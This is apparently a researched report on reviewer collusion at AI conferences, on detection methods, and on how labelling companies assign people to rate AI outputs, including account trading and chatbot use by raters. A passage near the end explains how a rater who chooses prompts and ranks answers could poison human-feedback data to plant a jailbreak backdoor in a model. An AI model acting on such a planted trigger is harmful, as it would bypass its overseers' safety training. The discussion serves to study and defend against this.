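
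- **Concentrated bids:** at least 40% of the reviewer's positive bids were on papers by one author.
- **Mutual bids:** the reviewer and an author had bid on each other's papers, and these bids made up at least 60% of all the positive bids that the two had made.

Suppose that A and B each make ten positive bids. Nine of A's are on papers by B, and three of B's are on papers by A. A breaks the 40% rule, but B, at 30%, does not. Their mutual bids come to 12 out of 20, or 60%, so the mutual-bid rule catches B as well. That rule can only add the partners of people whom the 40% rule has already caught, because if both members of a pair are below 40%, their combined share is too.

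Neither rule catches two people with one paper each who agree to bid on each other's papers. If each makes nine positive bids, only one of the nine (11%) goes to the partner. A reviewer with nine positive bids would have to bid on at least four papers by the same author to break the 40% rule. The rules are therefore better suited to catching people who support one prolific author than to catching pairs of strangers who look for bidding partners online.

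Leyton-Brown and colleagues accepted that the rules would also catch honest people, particularly in small fields. They considered the harm small because the typical paper had 1,446 reviewers who met the organisers' standard for being qualified. They also checked bids by hand and found that the software had already removed every one they judged problematic. This is only mildly reassuring, because a modest exchange of bids would not look problematic to a person either.

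The assignment program then discouraged 2-cycles without forbidding them. A ban would have left some papers with poor reviewers or too few. The program subtracted 0.05 from the total score each time two reviewers who had bid on each other's papers were both assigned them, so avoiding a 2-cycle could reduce similarity by at most 0.05. It also subtracted 0.3 for putting two past co-authors on the same paper and added 0.1 for each different region among a paper's reviewers.

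Leyton-Brown and colleagues measured the effect by rerunning the 2021 assignment as a single round of 26,916 reviewer-paper matches. The rerun contained 42 mutual-bid 2-cycles, 84.6% fewer than without the penalties and rewards, which implies about 270 without them. The 2-cycle penalty reduced quality by only 0.01%, so most 2-cycles had an alternative almost as good.

AAAI's 2020 method had no rule against 2-cycles, yet it produced just 22 on the same data. Leyton-Brown and colleagues think this is because the method gave less weight to positive bids. If they are right, relying less on bids can prevent 2-cycles at least as well as penalising them.

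They later recommended a stricter penalty, which applies separately to each assignment between two reviewers who bid on each other's papers. The 2021 penalty applied only if both got the other's paper, so it did not discourage one-sided favours.

### The 2026 system

Later AAAI conferences used all or part of this system until 2024. In 2025 AAAI went back to maximising only the total score. For 2026 it adopted Cui and colleagues' program, which randomises assignments and penalises 2-cycles. The program also penalises assigning past co-authors to review the same paper, and rewards geographic diversity.

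Randomisation alone does little to prevent 2-cycles if the probability cap is high. On a simulated conference with 20,000 papers, standard assignment produced 86 mutual-bid 2-cycles. Capping assignment probabilities at 0.9 also left 86, and perturbed maximisation, which spreads the probabilities more widely, left 117. The new program left one and took 18 minutes. The 2021 method left none but took almost five hours.

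For two reviewers who have bid on each other's papers, let x and y be their probabilities of getting them. The program subtracts

λ(x + y)²

from the total, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one reviewer is certain to get the other's paper and the other has no chance, the penalty is λ. If both are certain, it is 4λ. The program therefore discourages one-sided matches between mutual bidders as well, though less strongly than complete 2-cycles.

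AAAI reviewed papers in two phases and rejected some of the weakest after the first. Cui and colleagues ran standard assignment on the same data for comparison.

| Measure | Phase 1, standard | Phase 1, new | Phase 2, standard | Phase 2, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment quality | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Mutual-bid 2-cycles | 950 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| Past co-author pairs on the same paper | 1,028 | 158 | 637 | 240 |
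| Geographic diversity | 0.555 | 0.747 | 0.627 | 0.662 |

Little of the lost quality came from the penalty on 2-cycles. When Cui and colleagues switched off that penalty in a separate test, 197 2-cycles appeared and quality rose by only 0.1%. Switching off the geographic reward raised quality by 0.8%.

The geographic reward is less directly related to reciprocal reviewing than the 2-cycle penalty is. It spreads a paper's reviewers across regions, which makes it harder for a group of neighbours to fill the panel. But it doesn't keep reviewers geographically separate from authors, so one reviewer can still come from the author's own city.

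### Fewer cycles or less collusion?

The fall from 950 to 0 shows that the software avoided 2-cycles, as it was programmed to do, but AAAI's figures can't show whether collusion also fell.

Nobody knows how many of the 950 pairs had made a deal. The members of each pair had bid on each other's papers, but people who work on the same topic often do so out of interest, so most of the pairs may well have been innocent. The rate also does not suggest a surge in bidding pacts, since without penalties both the 2021 and the 2026 data produced roughly one mutual-bid 2-cycle per 100 assignments, though the two conferences differed in other ways.

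Any pairs who had a deal may still have carried out half of it, because avoiding a 2-cycle requires removing only one of its two assignments. The reviewer who kept an assignment could do the favour, and the partner could return it at a later conference. Most reviewers who made positive bids also still received only papers they had bid on.

AAAI could learn more by checking cases where one mutual bidder was assigned the other's paper and comparing that reviewer's score with those of the paper's other reviewers. If mutual bidders consistently give higher scores, some of them may be colluding, although they may also just like work that resembles their own. If the difference in scores shrank after a rule change, that would be better evidence that the change worked than a count of cycles.

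### The rules for AAAI-27

After receiving reports of coordinated bidding, AAAI announced three rules for its 2027 conference:

- **A ban:** the software may not create any 2-cycle between people who bid on each other's papers, in the main assignment runs of either phase.
- **A heavy penalty:** the software avoids 2-cycles that arise without bids where it can, but may create them if a field is narrow or reviewers are short of capacity.
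- **An audit:** the program committee checks the reviews in any remaining 2-cycles for unusual or unsupported scores. This includes mutual-bid 2-cycles that arise after the main runs, for example when organisers bring in emergency reviewers.

Judging by the 2026 figures, the ban should do very little harm, and it is a simple rule for AAAI to announce. The penalty fills a gap in the 2026 system, which acted only on 2-cycles with mutual bids. Colluders who get each other's papers by manipulating text scores, as Hsieh and colleagues did in their experiment, would not need to bid. AAAI did not specify how it would treat a 2-cycle in which only one person had bid.

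The audit is the only one of the three rules that looks at what reviewers wrote. It is practical because few 2-cycles should remain. But colluders could pass it by giving only scores that a fair expert might give, like some of those in Zhou and colleagues' simulation. The audit also doesn't cover reviewers who do one-way favours or belong to a ring of three or more.

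## Can colluders be detected from their bids?

A probability cap or a ban on 2-cycles restricts honest reviewers as well as colluders, and it does not reveal who is colluding. If organisers could identify the colluders, they could leave most other assignments alone. Bids are an obvious place to look, because members of a ring that relies on bidding have to bid on each other's papers.

### Bids as a network

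Bids can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for every reviewer who has submitted a paper, and an arrow from A to B if A has bid on at least one of B's papers. A group of k reviewers can have at most k(k − 1) arrows among its members. The group's density is the share of these possible arrows that exist. Four reviewers can have 12 arrows, so nine arrows give a density of 75%. If all the members of a ring bid on one another's papers, its density is 100%.

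Detection software searches the diagram for suspiciously dense groups. Researchers have caught fake followers on Twitter in a similar way. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such methods also find collusion rings.

They used two sets of bids. One came from the 2021 International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS) and covered 526 papers and 596 reviewers, 398 of whom counted as authors. The bids were real, but the data did not show who had written which paper, so the researchers picked three people at random from each paper's list of conflicts of interest to serve as its authors. The other came from Wu and colleagues' simulated conference, which had real authors but artificial bids, with 2,483 reviewers, including 984 authors.

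Jecmen and colleagues treated all these bids as honest. Reviewers could opt out of the AAMAS data, and a colluder would probably have done so. Before adding any colluders, the researchers counted the dense groups that already existed:

| Group size | AAMAS, density 100% | AAMAS, density 90% or more | Simulated, density 100% | Simulated, density 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,652 | 1,652 |
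| 4 | 455 | 3,608 | 1,234 | 4,225 |
| 6 | 13 | 1,412 | 520 | 4,679 |
| 8 | 0 | 881 | 54 | 9,596 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 4,597 |

The counts overlap, because a fully connected group of six contains six groups of five. Some counts for larger groups may be too low, since the researchers stopped each search after 24 hours. Even so, dense groups are clearly common among honest reviewers. With 1,113 pairs in the AAMAS data, the average author had exchanged bids with five or six others.

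Shared interests explain these groups and many 2-cycles, so software that has only this diagram can't distinguish a pair with a deal from a pair without one. This is a serious limitation because the public offers that Xing and Brian found were for deals between two people.

### Searching for planted rings

Larger rings should be easier to find. To test this, Jecmen and colleagues picked authors at random and added bids among them until the group reached a chosen density. They varied the group size from 2 to 34 and planted 50 rings for each combination of size and density.

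They measured success by overlap, which is the number of people in both the ring and the group the software returned, divided by the number in either. If a ring has ten members and the software returns ten people, five of whom are in it, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%.

The software was not given the size of the ring, so each method needed a rule for comparing groups of different sizes. The researchers tried the densest-group method, TellTail and Fraudar, which Zhou and colleagues later used in their simulation. They also tried a quasi-clique rule, which chooses the group whose number of arrows most exceeds one-third of the number possible.

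The densest-group method searches for the group with the most arrows per member, so it favours large groups. A fully connected ring of ten has nine arrows per member, while a group of 300 with only 11% of the possible arrows has about 33. In the AAMAS data, the method returned groups with about 11% of the possible arrows.

The quasi-clique rule has a milder form of the same problem. A full ring of ten has all 90 possible arrows, 60 more than one-third of them. A group of 40 with a density of 40% has 624 of its 1,560 possible arrows, 104 more than one-third, so the rule scores the looser group higher.

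TellTail, which allows for how active a group's members are in general, was the best method overall on the arrow diagram. The table shows its average overlap with the planted rings:

| Ring size | AAMAS, density 100% | AAMAS, density 80% | Simulated, density 100% | Simulated, density 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 14 | 85% | 2% | 78% | 5% |
| 18 | 100% | 2% | 99% | 66% |
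| 22 | 100% | 94% | 100% | 94% |

The results improve abruptly because the software returns only the most suspicious group. It flags an honest group until the ring looks more suspicious than every honest group, and then it flags the ring.

Jecmen and colleagues also tested software that could use individual bids, so that bidding on five of a colleague's papers counted for more than bidding on one. A version of the quasi-clique rule adapted to these bids produced the best result for ten colluders who bid on all of one another's papers, an average overlap of 31% in the AAMAS data. On the simulated conference, no method exceeded about 3%. Because the results varied widely from ring to ring, the 31% probably combines some rings that the software largely found with others that it missed entirely.

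Better software might improve on this, since neither dataset contained an honest group of ten with a density of 100%. When TellTail missed such a ring in the AAMAS data, it typically returned a group with a density of only 57%. But this argument applies only to large, fully connected rings. A looser ring would resemble thousands of honest groups. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, one search flagged 14 of the future colluders when they bid honestly and only 12 when they colluded.

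### What undetected rings achieved

An undetected ring matters only if its members are assigned the papers they want, so Jecmen and colleagues ran the assignment with the colluders' bids included. In the AAMAS data, when rings of 16 made 80% of the possible bids on members' papers, 30% of those papers had at least one colluder as a reviewer. About 54% of the members had a paper reviewed by another member. In the simulated conference, the corresponding figures were 24% and 35%.

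They describe these rings as undetected, which is a slight overstatement for AAMAS, where the best method had an average overlap of 53% with them. Rings of ten are a clearer example. When their members made 80% of the possible bids, the best overlap was 10%, yet the rings placed a colluder on 21% of their papers, and 44% of members benefited.

Colluding pairs were almost impossible to detect but also achieved little. In the AAMAS data, only 4% of their papers got the partner as a reviewer, compared with a 31% success rate for plain bids in Xing and Brian's simulation. This is probably because Jecmen and colleagues chose colluders at random, so partners often worked on different topics, and because the colluders kept their ordinary bids, which competed with the collusive ones. Real partners can choose each other by subject, which would make their bids more successful and also place them among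 honest colleagues who bid on the same papers.

### What people did when asked to collude

Planted rings follow a programmer's idea of collusion, whereas *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* shows how people collude in a mock conference. The participants, mostly computer science PhD students, were taking a graduate AI course at Carnegie Mellon University. They acted as reviewers for a conference with 28 paper titles. The researchers gave each student three areas of expertise, authorship of one paper, and, in most cases, one to three partners. The six students without partners received a target paper instead.

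The students first bid according to their own interests. They then received instructions to coordinate with their partners to review one another's papers, and a warning that the organisers might notice suspicious bids. Of the 56 students invited, 35 completed the honest round and 31 completed the malicious one.

The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the student got at least one target paper. They tested each colluding group in a conference otherwise made up of honest bidders. The two most common strategies, which 20 of the 31 students used, succeeded every time. Some of the more elaborate strategies did worse, partly because they depended on guessing what other reviewers would want.

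Three simple detectors then ranked all 28 reviewers by suspicion:

| What the detector looked for | Average position of colluders |
|---|---|
| Many refusals and few positive bids | About a quarter of the way down the list |
| Pairs who bid on each other's papers | About halfway |
| Bids that did not fit the general pattern | About halfway |

If the order were random, honest and dishonest reviewers would both rank halfway down the list on average. By that standard, only the first detector was useful. Even with that detector, an organiser working down the list would typically reach about seven other people before a given colluder.

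The researchers also created an artificial dataset with 5,000 papers and 5,000 reviewers. Searching it for mutual bids detected colluders extremely well, except in groups whose members avoided bidding on each other's papers directly. This result is probably too optimistic, because its honest reviewers bid at random on papers in broad subject areas and so rarely bid on each other's work. The AAMAS reviewers, who had real interests, did so very often.

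### Looking at reviews instead of bids

Colluders also leave evidence in their reviews. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) presents a test for settings where people rank one another's work, such as students grading their classmates. The test checks whether reviewers rank their rivals' work unfairly to improve their own position, which is a simpler kind of cheating than collusion.

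The test has three steps:

1. For each reviewer, compare the final position of their own work with the average position it would have had if they had ranked the others at random. Add up these differences.
2. Shuffle the record of who wrote what, without making anyone the author of work they judged, and calculate the total again. Repeat this many times.
3. Raise the alarm if the real total is more favourable to the authors than nearly all the shuffled ones.

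If reviewers are honest, it should make no difference whose work is whose, so the real total should look like the others. Stelmakh and colleagues proved that the chance of a false alarm will not exceed a limit the organisers choose, such as 5%. The proof assumes that reviewers' own work does not affect which work they judge or how their honest opinions vary. Ordinary conference assignment conflicts with this assumption because it gives reviewers papers similar to their own.

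The researchers tried out the test on 55 students whose task was to cheat in a ranking game. The students played four rounds against honest computer players and a fifth against one another. Given impartial rankings, the test detected the cheating 61%, 57%, 87% and 100% of the time in the first four rounds. Without them, the rates were 17%, 2%, 16% and 1%, so in two rounds it did worse than a test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time. Both versions did poorly in the fifth round, which Stelmakh and colleagues attribute to an unlucky assignment.

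The impartial rankings in the experiment were the correct answers, which a teacher might have but a conference does not. The test also detects only that somebody in the group is cheating, so organisers would not know whom to investigate.

*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues, 2026) looks for particular groups of colluders. Its method removes a suspected group's reviews and measures how many of the group's papers would lose their places and how much other people's scores would rise. It also checks for unusual disagreement among the reviewers of the group's papers. It compares these results with those for random groups of the same size.

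They tested this on 2,594 submissions to ICLR 2021, with simulated rings whose members were 2.5 times as likely as chance to get one another's papers. With a false-alarm rate of at most 1% for each measure and group tested, the combined method was almost certain to detect most kinds of ring once they had about 20 members. However, much of that success came from detecting unfairly low scores for outsiders. The main measure for rings that only promote their own papers needed about 50 members.

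ICLR does not release reviewers' identities, so Rabinovitz and colleagues also had to assign the honest reviewers at random. Their data therefore lacked groups of like-minded researchers who sincerely admire one another's work, and such groups could trigger false alarms at a real conference. Score-based detection may eventually help with large rings, but these results give no evidence that it can identify two people who trade favours.

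### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a fairly good detector would mostly flag honest reviewers, because colluders are probably a small minority. Suppose 100 of a conference's 10,000 reviewers collude, and a test catches 60% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 60 colluders and 495 of the 9,900 honest reviewers, so only 60 of the 555 flags, about 11%, would be right.

The 5% is the chance that an innocent person gets flagged. It is easy to confuse this with the chance that a flagged person is innocent, which is 89%.

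The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of reviewers who collude, s the share of colluders whom the test catches, and f the share of honest reviewers whom it wrongly flags. The table changes one figure at a time:

| Case | Colluders flagged | Honest reviewers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 495 | 11% |
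| Test catches every colluder | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Test wrongly flags 1% | 60 | 99 | 38% |
| Test wrongly flags 0.1% | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 1,000 reviewers collude | 600 | 450 | 57% |

Reducing false accusations raises the share of correct flags much more than catching more colluders does. For 95% of flags to be correct in the original example, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 3,100 honest reviewers. The example is also optimistic, because the detectors in Xing and Brian's simulation caught far fewer colluders at the same false-alarm limit. Since nobody knows how many reviewers collude, organisers can't work out what share of their own flags is correct.

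A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Suppose organisers apply such a test, with the same error rates, to the 555 people flagged. It would flag 36 of the 60 colluders and about 25 of the 495 honest reviewers, so 59% of the remaining flags would be right. But the mistakes are likely to be related, which makes a second flag much weaker evidence than it would be if they were unrelated. For example, two honest specialists in a small field may bid on each other's papers, like each other's work, and do both again next year.

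### What a flag can justify

Whether an 11% chance of guilt is enough depends on what the organisers do with it. Precautions protect a paper without deciding whether anyone cheated:

- **Ignoring bids:** The software assigns the reviewer by text matching and subject area alone. AAAI discarded some suspicious bids in this way in 2021.
- **Reassigning a paper:** Another qualified person reviews it, and the flagged reviewer gets a different one.
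- **Auditing reviews:** An area chair checks whether the flagged reviewer's scores are unusually high and whether the written comments support them.

An honest reviewer who loses a preferred paper suffers a small, temporary harm, so organisers can reasonably accept many false alarms. They should still keep the flags confidential, because a list of people whose bids were ignored would look like a list of suspects. They should also check whether false alarms affect the same small fields every year.

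Precautions based on flags need to be compared with those that need no flags. In the example, reassigning papers would not affect the 40 colluders whom the test missed, whereas a probability cap limits every account. Jecmen and colleagues similarly class the large-scale blocking of suspicious matches as a way to limit collusion rather than detect it, and argue that researchers should compare it with other methods of limiting collusion.

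Punishment is different because rejecting someone's papers, banning them or reporting them to their employer can damage their career. If the organisers in the example banned everyone the test flagged, they would ban about eight innocent people for every colluder. Jecmen and colleagues therefore call for a thorough manual investigation before organisers take any action against a suspected ring.

Organisers can use a flag to decide where to start such an investigation, though they could not investigate 555 people as carefully as ACM investigated the ISCA case. To punish anyone, they need other evidence, such as false identities, messages in which people agree to trade reviews, or testimony from someone who received an offer.

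## How are people assigned to rate AI outputs, and what abuse is documented?

Conference organisers who suspect a reviewer can look up that person's papers, employer and co-authors. AI developers often know much less about the people who rate their models. Developers hire many raters through labelling companies that recruit online around the world, and a rater's past work usually leaves no public record.

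### Who the labellers are

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked internal documents, that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. The contractors try to make ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to present itself as human. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

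According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), companies such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit programmers, lawyers and bankers to train models for developers including OpenAI and Meta, at rates that reach $150 an hour or more. Outlier belongs to Scale AI, a labelling company in which Meta owns a 49% stake.

Most data workers probably aren't paid anything like that. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found a median wage of $15 an hour in a survey of 160 workers in the United States. The sample is small, and a union that campaigns for better conditions helped run the survey, but these are some of the few figures that come from the workers themselves.

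Some companies use their own employees. Meta drafted engineers to label data in its 6,500-person Applied AI unit, and *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit was in open revolt. A company that drafts staff can be much more certain who is doing the rating, but people who resent a task may not do it carefully.

### Entry tests

Before they could work on Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, labellers had to pass four tests, which Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2*:

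- The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style.
- In the second, candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 on written examples.
- The third had 31 questions in which candidates graded and ranked answers. They passed if they agreed with Meta's own team on more than 26.
- In the last, they wrote responses to at least six of 18 prompts and needed an average score above 4.

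The third test selects people who judge as Meta's staff would. This suits the case Coyne describes in which labellers stand in for a model's designers. It would work less well for gathering independent opinions, because it rejects people who have good reasons for disagreeing with the team.

Other projects require credentials. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons for the chip company NVIDIA. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering work experience for code, and fluency for languages other than English. The companies Scale AI and Translated supplied over 6,400 labellers from 77 countries and regions.

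### Who gets which item

Labellers often have less say over which items they rate than conference reviewers do. *Cheems*, a 2025 project on Chinese reward models, employed 29 full-time labellers with bachelor's degrees. Its software sorted prompts by category and assigned them to labellers by expertise and past performance. Wang and colleagues also divided labellers by subject, but in describing their data collection they do not explain how the two companies chose among the qualified people for each comparison.

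Workers have more choice on open marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where they pick small paid jobs from a list. This is a form of self-selection, though a worker usually chooses a type of job without knowing exactly which items are in it.

Many workers take whatever tasks appear in their queue. In the union's survey, 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $435 at the median wage of $15 an hour. Three hours of unpaid waiting would lower that rate to $13.59, and eight hours would lower it to $11.76.

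The survey also found that 87% regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. In conference peer review, this would be called poor assignment quality. Someone who has waited hours for work has a strong reason to accept such a task, and may then produce labels that look careless despite working honestly.

*Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026) describes people whom Outlier recruited as experts but who ended up combing through Instagram accounts or transcribing pornographic soundtracks. A Scale source told Down that workers did not have to continue with tasks that made them uncomfortable, but that right may be of little use to those with no other task to move to.

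### How many people judge each item

Conferences typically get three or four reviews of each paper. The number of labellers per item varies much more:

| Project | Labellers | People per item | Who chooses the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Mostly MTurk workers | 1 | The labeller |
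| *Cheems* | 29 full-time staff | 2, plus reviewers | The project |
| Wang and colleagues | Over 6,400 people hired through two companies | 3–5 | The researchers, from users' conversations |
| *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) | People recruited on the survey website Prolific | 25 | The researchers, from users' questions |

More opinions per item mean fewer items for the same money. *Artificial Hivemind* studied how much people's tastes differ, which required many opinions on each answer. Its 18,750 ratings therefore covered only 750 answers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons, each judged by one person. They hoped a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one.

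A developer who collects several labels for each item can discard one that disagrees with the rest. In Wang and colleagues' project, labellers scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first was much better) to 3 (the second was much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three labels that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. For example, if five people chose 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the rule would keep 2, 2 and 1, and the final score would be 2. The researchers dropped the item if the three closest labels were more than two points apart, or if any labeller found neither answer valid.

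This protects the data against one careless or dishonest person, but not against three people who agreed on their answer beforehand, because the software would keep their answer and discard the two honest labels.

Discarding labels also makes agreement look better than it was. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and acknowledge that removing outliers helped raise it. Bai and colleagues did not filter their workers by agreement. When they checked afterwards, Anthropic's researchers and the workers had preferred the same answer only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Honest people evidently disagree a lot about chatbot answers, so a labeller who often disagrees with colleagues isn't necessarily careless.

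Some projects also pay people to check other people's labels. In *Cheems*, two labellers judged each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. They discussed any disagreements, and unresolved cases went to other teams and finally to the developers. Scale had "queue managers" who reviewed and approved contributors' work. OpenAI's contractors include a similar second tier of reviewers.

The choice of labelling company may also affect ratings. Labellers at Scale tended to call one answer clearly better, while those at Translated more often saw little difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained people to give stronger judgments, but the prompts also differed, so the companies may not be the cause.

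### When one person asks the question and judges the answer

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, point out a weakness in Bai and colleagues' data, which is that a single person both chose each prompt and ranked the two answers to it.

Bai and colleagues report that a worker typed a message to the model on any topic, saw two replies and picked one. The conversation continued from that reply with the worker's next message. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the red-teaming version, workers tried to get harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

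A conference reviewer who wants to judge a particular paper can bid on it but may not be assigned it. These workers could always judge a subject of their choice by asking the model about it. They were not quite like authors reviewing their own papers, because they did not write the answers. But a dishonest worker could have chosen which subject to influence the model on and in which direction. Rando and Tramèr designed their experiments on poisoned training data around this possibility.

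Early in the project, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep by reading their conversations, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well. This would have caught someone who typed nonsense, but not a thoughtful writer who wanted to skew the ratings.

The researchers invited the selected workers to a shared Slack channel so that they could report problems and make sure their pay was fair. Workers used it to get higher pay for slow tasks. They could also have got to know one another there, although the researchers treated their judgments as separate. Nothing suggests that anyone misused the channel.

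Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person choose the prompt and another rank the answers. They add that Bai and colleagues did not try this because having one person do both had given good results.

Several later projects separate writing prompts from rating answers. Wang and colleagues took prompts from public collections of conversations with ChatGPT, had 17 other models write the answers, and gave both to labellers who had written neither. On Project Lily, ChatGPT's users write the prompts and contractors judge the replies. Labellers in either project can't simply invent a question to influence how its answers are rated, though a contractor who also uses ChatGPT could in principle be given their own conversation to judge.

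This is not a general rule, however. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Nearly everyone interviewed was training language models, for example by writing prompts or evaluating outputs. For Llama 3, Meta combined two other roles, judging answers and improving them. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), labellers picked the better of two answers and were then encouraged to improve it by editing it themselves or telling the model what to change.

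### The trade in accounts

An entry test works only if the person who passes it also does the work. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, found people buying, selling and sharing Outlier accounts that had passed the company's checks.

The trade exists largely because of differences in pay. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, Outlier pays the customary rate in each worker's country, so European and American accounts earn far more than Indian ones. Under Scale's policy, as Wang and colleagues describe it, pay also depends on regional living costs, the project and the skills required. Some experienced workers have also lost legitimate access. Remotasks, another Scale platform, ran a large operation in Kenya until closing it in March 2024.

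Two reporters went undercover and learned how the trade works:

1. An organiser finds someone in a well-paid country who will lend their name, address, phone number and identity document.
2. The organiser opens an account through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a private home in that country. Outlier looks for ordinary virtual private networks (VPNs), which also hide a user's location but are easier to recognise.
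3. The resident confirms the phone number and uploads the identity document.
4. Once Outlier has verified the account, the organiser can sell it. Alternatively, the registered owner keeps it, lets somebody else do the tasks and takes a share of the pay.

The reporters found a WhatsApp group with about 1,000 members. One man they met there said he obtained ten false accounts a day. They let him start an application in the name of an invented Spanish resident but stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so they did not find out whether the account would have passed.

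They also tried to buy an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. After they paid $100 in two instalments, the seller demanded another $50 and never handed over the account. Some sellers are evidently cheating buyers, so the size of these groups doesn't reliably show how many traded accounts are in use.

Other conversations gave better evidence that people work on borrowed accounts. When the reporters advertised for someone to do Outlier tasks for 40% of the earnings, several Kenyans replied. One showed them a Canadian account he had used the week before and said its owner gave him half the pay. Another, who specialised in mathematics, had images of his work on an Italian account. A third said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

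At $35 an hour, a 40% share would be $14 for the person doing the work and $21 for the person lending a name. The worker's share is close to the median wage in the American survey. A skilled mathematician in Nairobi would have good reason to accept such a deal, but does not seem to be its main beneficiary.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass an identity check before getting work, and that the company also monitors behaviour for signs of fraud, investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that these checks sometimes work. An American student who worked for Outlier in Germany also noticed that it was banning many more people.

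Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake accounts with labelling companies. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider told it about them. The major labelling companies forbid reselling accounts and say they have safeguards against it, but internal documents showed Scale had struggled with duplicate accounts and disguised locations for years.

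Stricter checks can also shut out people who did good work. *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* (Ukoh, 2026), an opinionated article about Nigeria, describes people posting videos that showed others how to get around Outlier's location limits. Thousands of new accounts followed. Outlier responded by demanding government identification and freezing accounts, including those of people who had quietly worked there for months.

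These cases are good evidence that labelling companies often do not know who is doing the rating, but much weaker evidence that the ratings are bad. Someone using a borrowed account may be better qualified than its owner, and one of the Kenyan workers told AlgorithmWatch that the way to keep an account was to submit good work. The risk is that an AI developer's information about each labeller's country, qualifications and test results may describe someone else. One organiser with 40 accounts could also supply several of the supposedly independent ratings of an item, though AlgorithmWatch did not find anyone doing this.

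### "Spam" in Scale's work for Google

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises what Inc. magazine found in internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale programme that trained Google's AI systems. Experts in relevant fields should have done the work, but between March 2023 and April 2024 the programme received large amounts of what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and explanations that contributors had copied from a chatbot.

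Former workers told Inc. that many of the people responsible still got paid, and that some used a VPN to come back after Scale removed them. One former queue manager said clients asked for people with particular degrees, but nobody checked whether contributors had them. The manager also said that Scale's Allocations team, which assigned contributors to projects, once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team.

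Nobody had to manipulate the assignment in that incident, because Scale itself sent unsuitable people to the project. However, the figure of 800 is one person's recollection, and a contributor without the right degree may have been struggling with a task rather than trying to cheat.

A Scale spokesperson said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. In that statement, Scale did not deny that people submitted spam. We cannot tell from Scale's reply, or from the documents as Landymore describes them, how much spam reached customers.

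Some of Scale's countermeasures were crude. Memos called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such bans punish honest people along with cheats and probably increase demand for accounts registered elsewhere.

Scale also misjudged some workers. It kept project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, and in some cases edit, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The files included confidential instructions for Google's projects and lists that marked some workers as high quality or as cheats, and others as "mistakenly banned". A false alarm may leave a labeller unable to pay the rent, while a conference reviewer may lose only the chance to review one preferred paper.

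### Labellers who let AI do the work

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI themselves. Two of the three current contractors who spoke to Cox knew of such dismissals. One said supervisors had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Another contractor shared what appeared to be their own termination letter and said they had needed "a little boost" with joyless work.

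Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Neither Mercor nor OpenAI gave a number in the article, so the share of affected ratings is unknown.

Labellers' use of chatbots matters because developers pay for human opinions to learn something they cannot get from a model. Wang and colleagues, who also prohibited AI tools, note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of similar models. Two labellers who ask the same chatbot also give only one opinion between them, even if they have never met.

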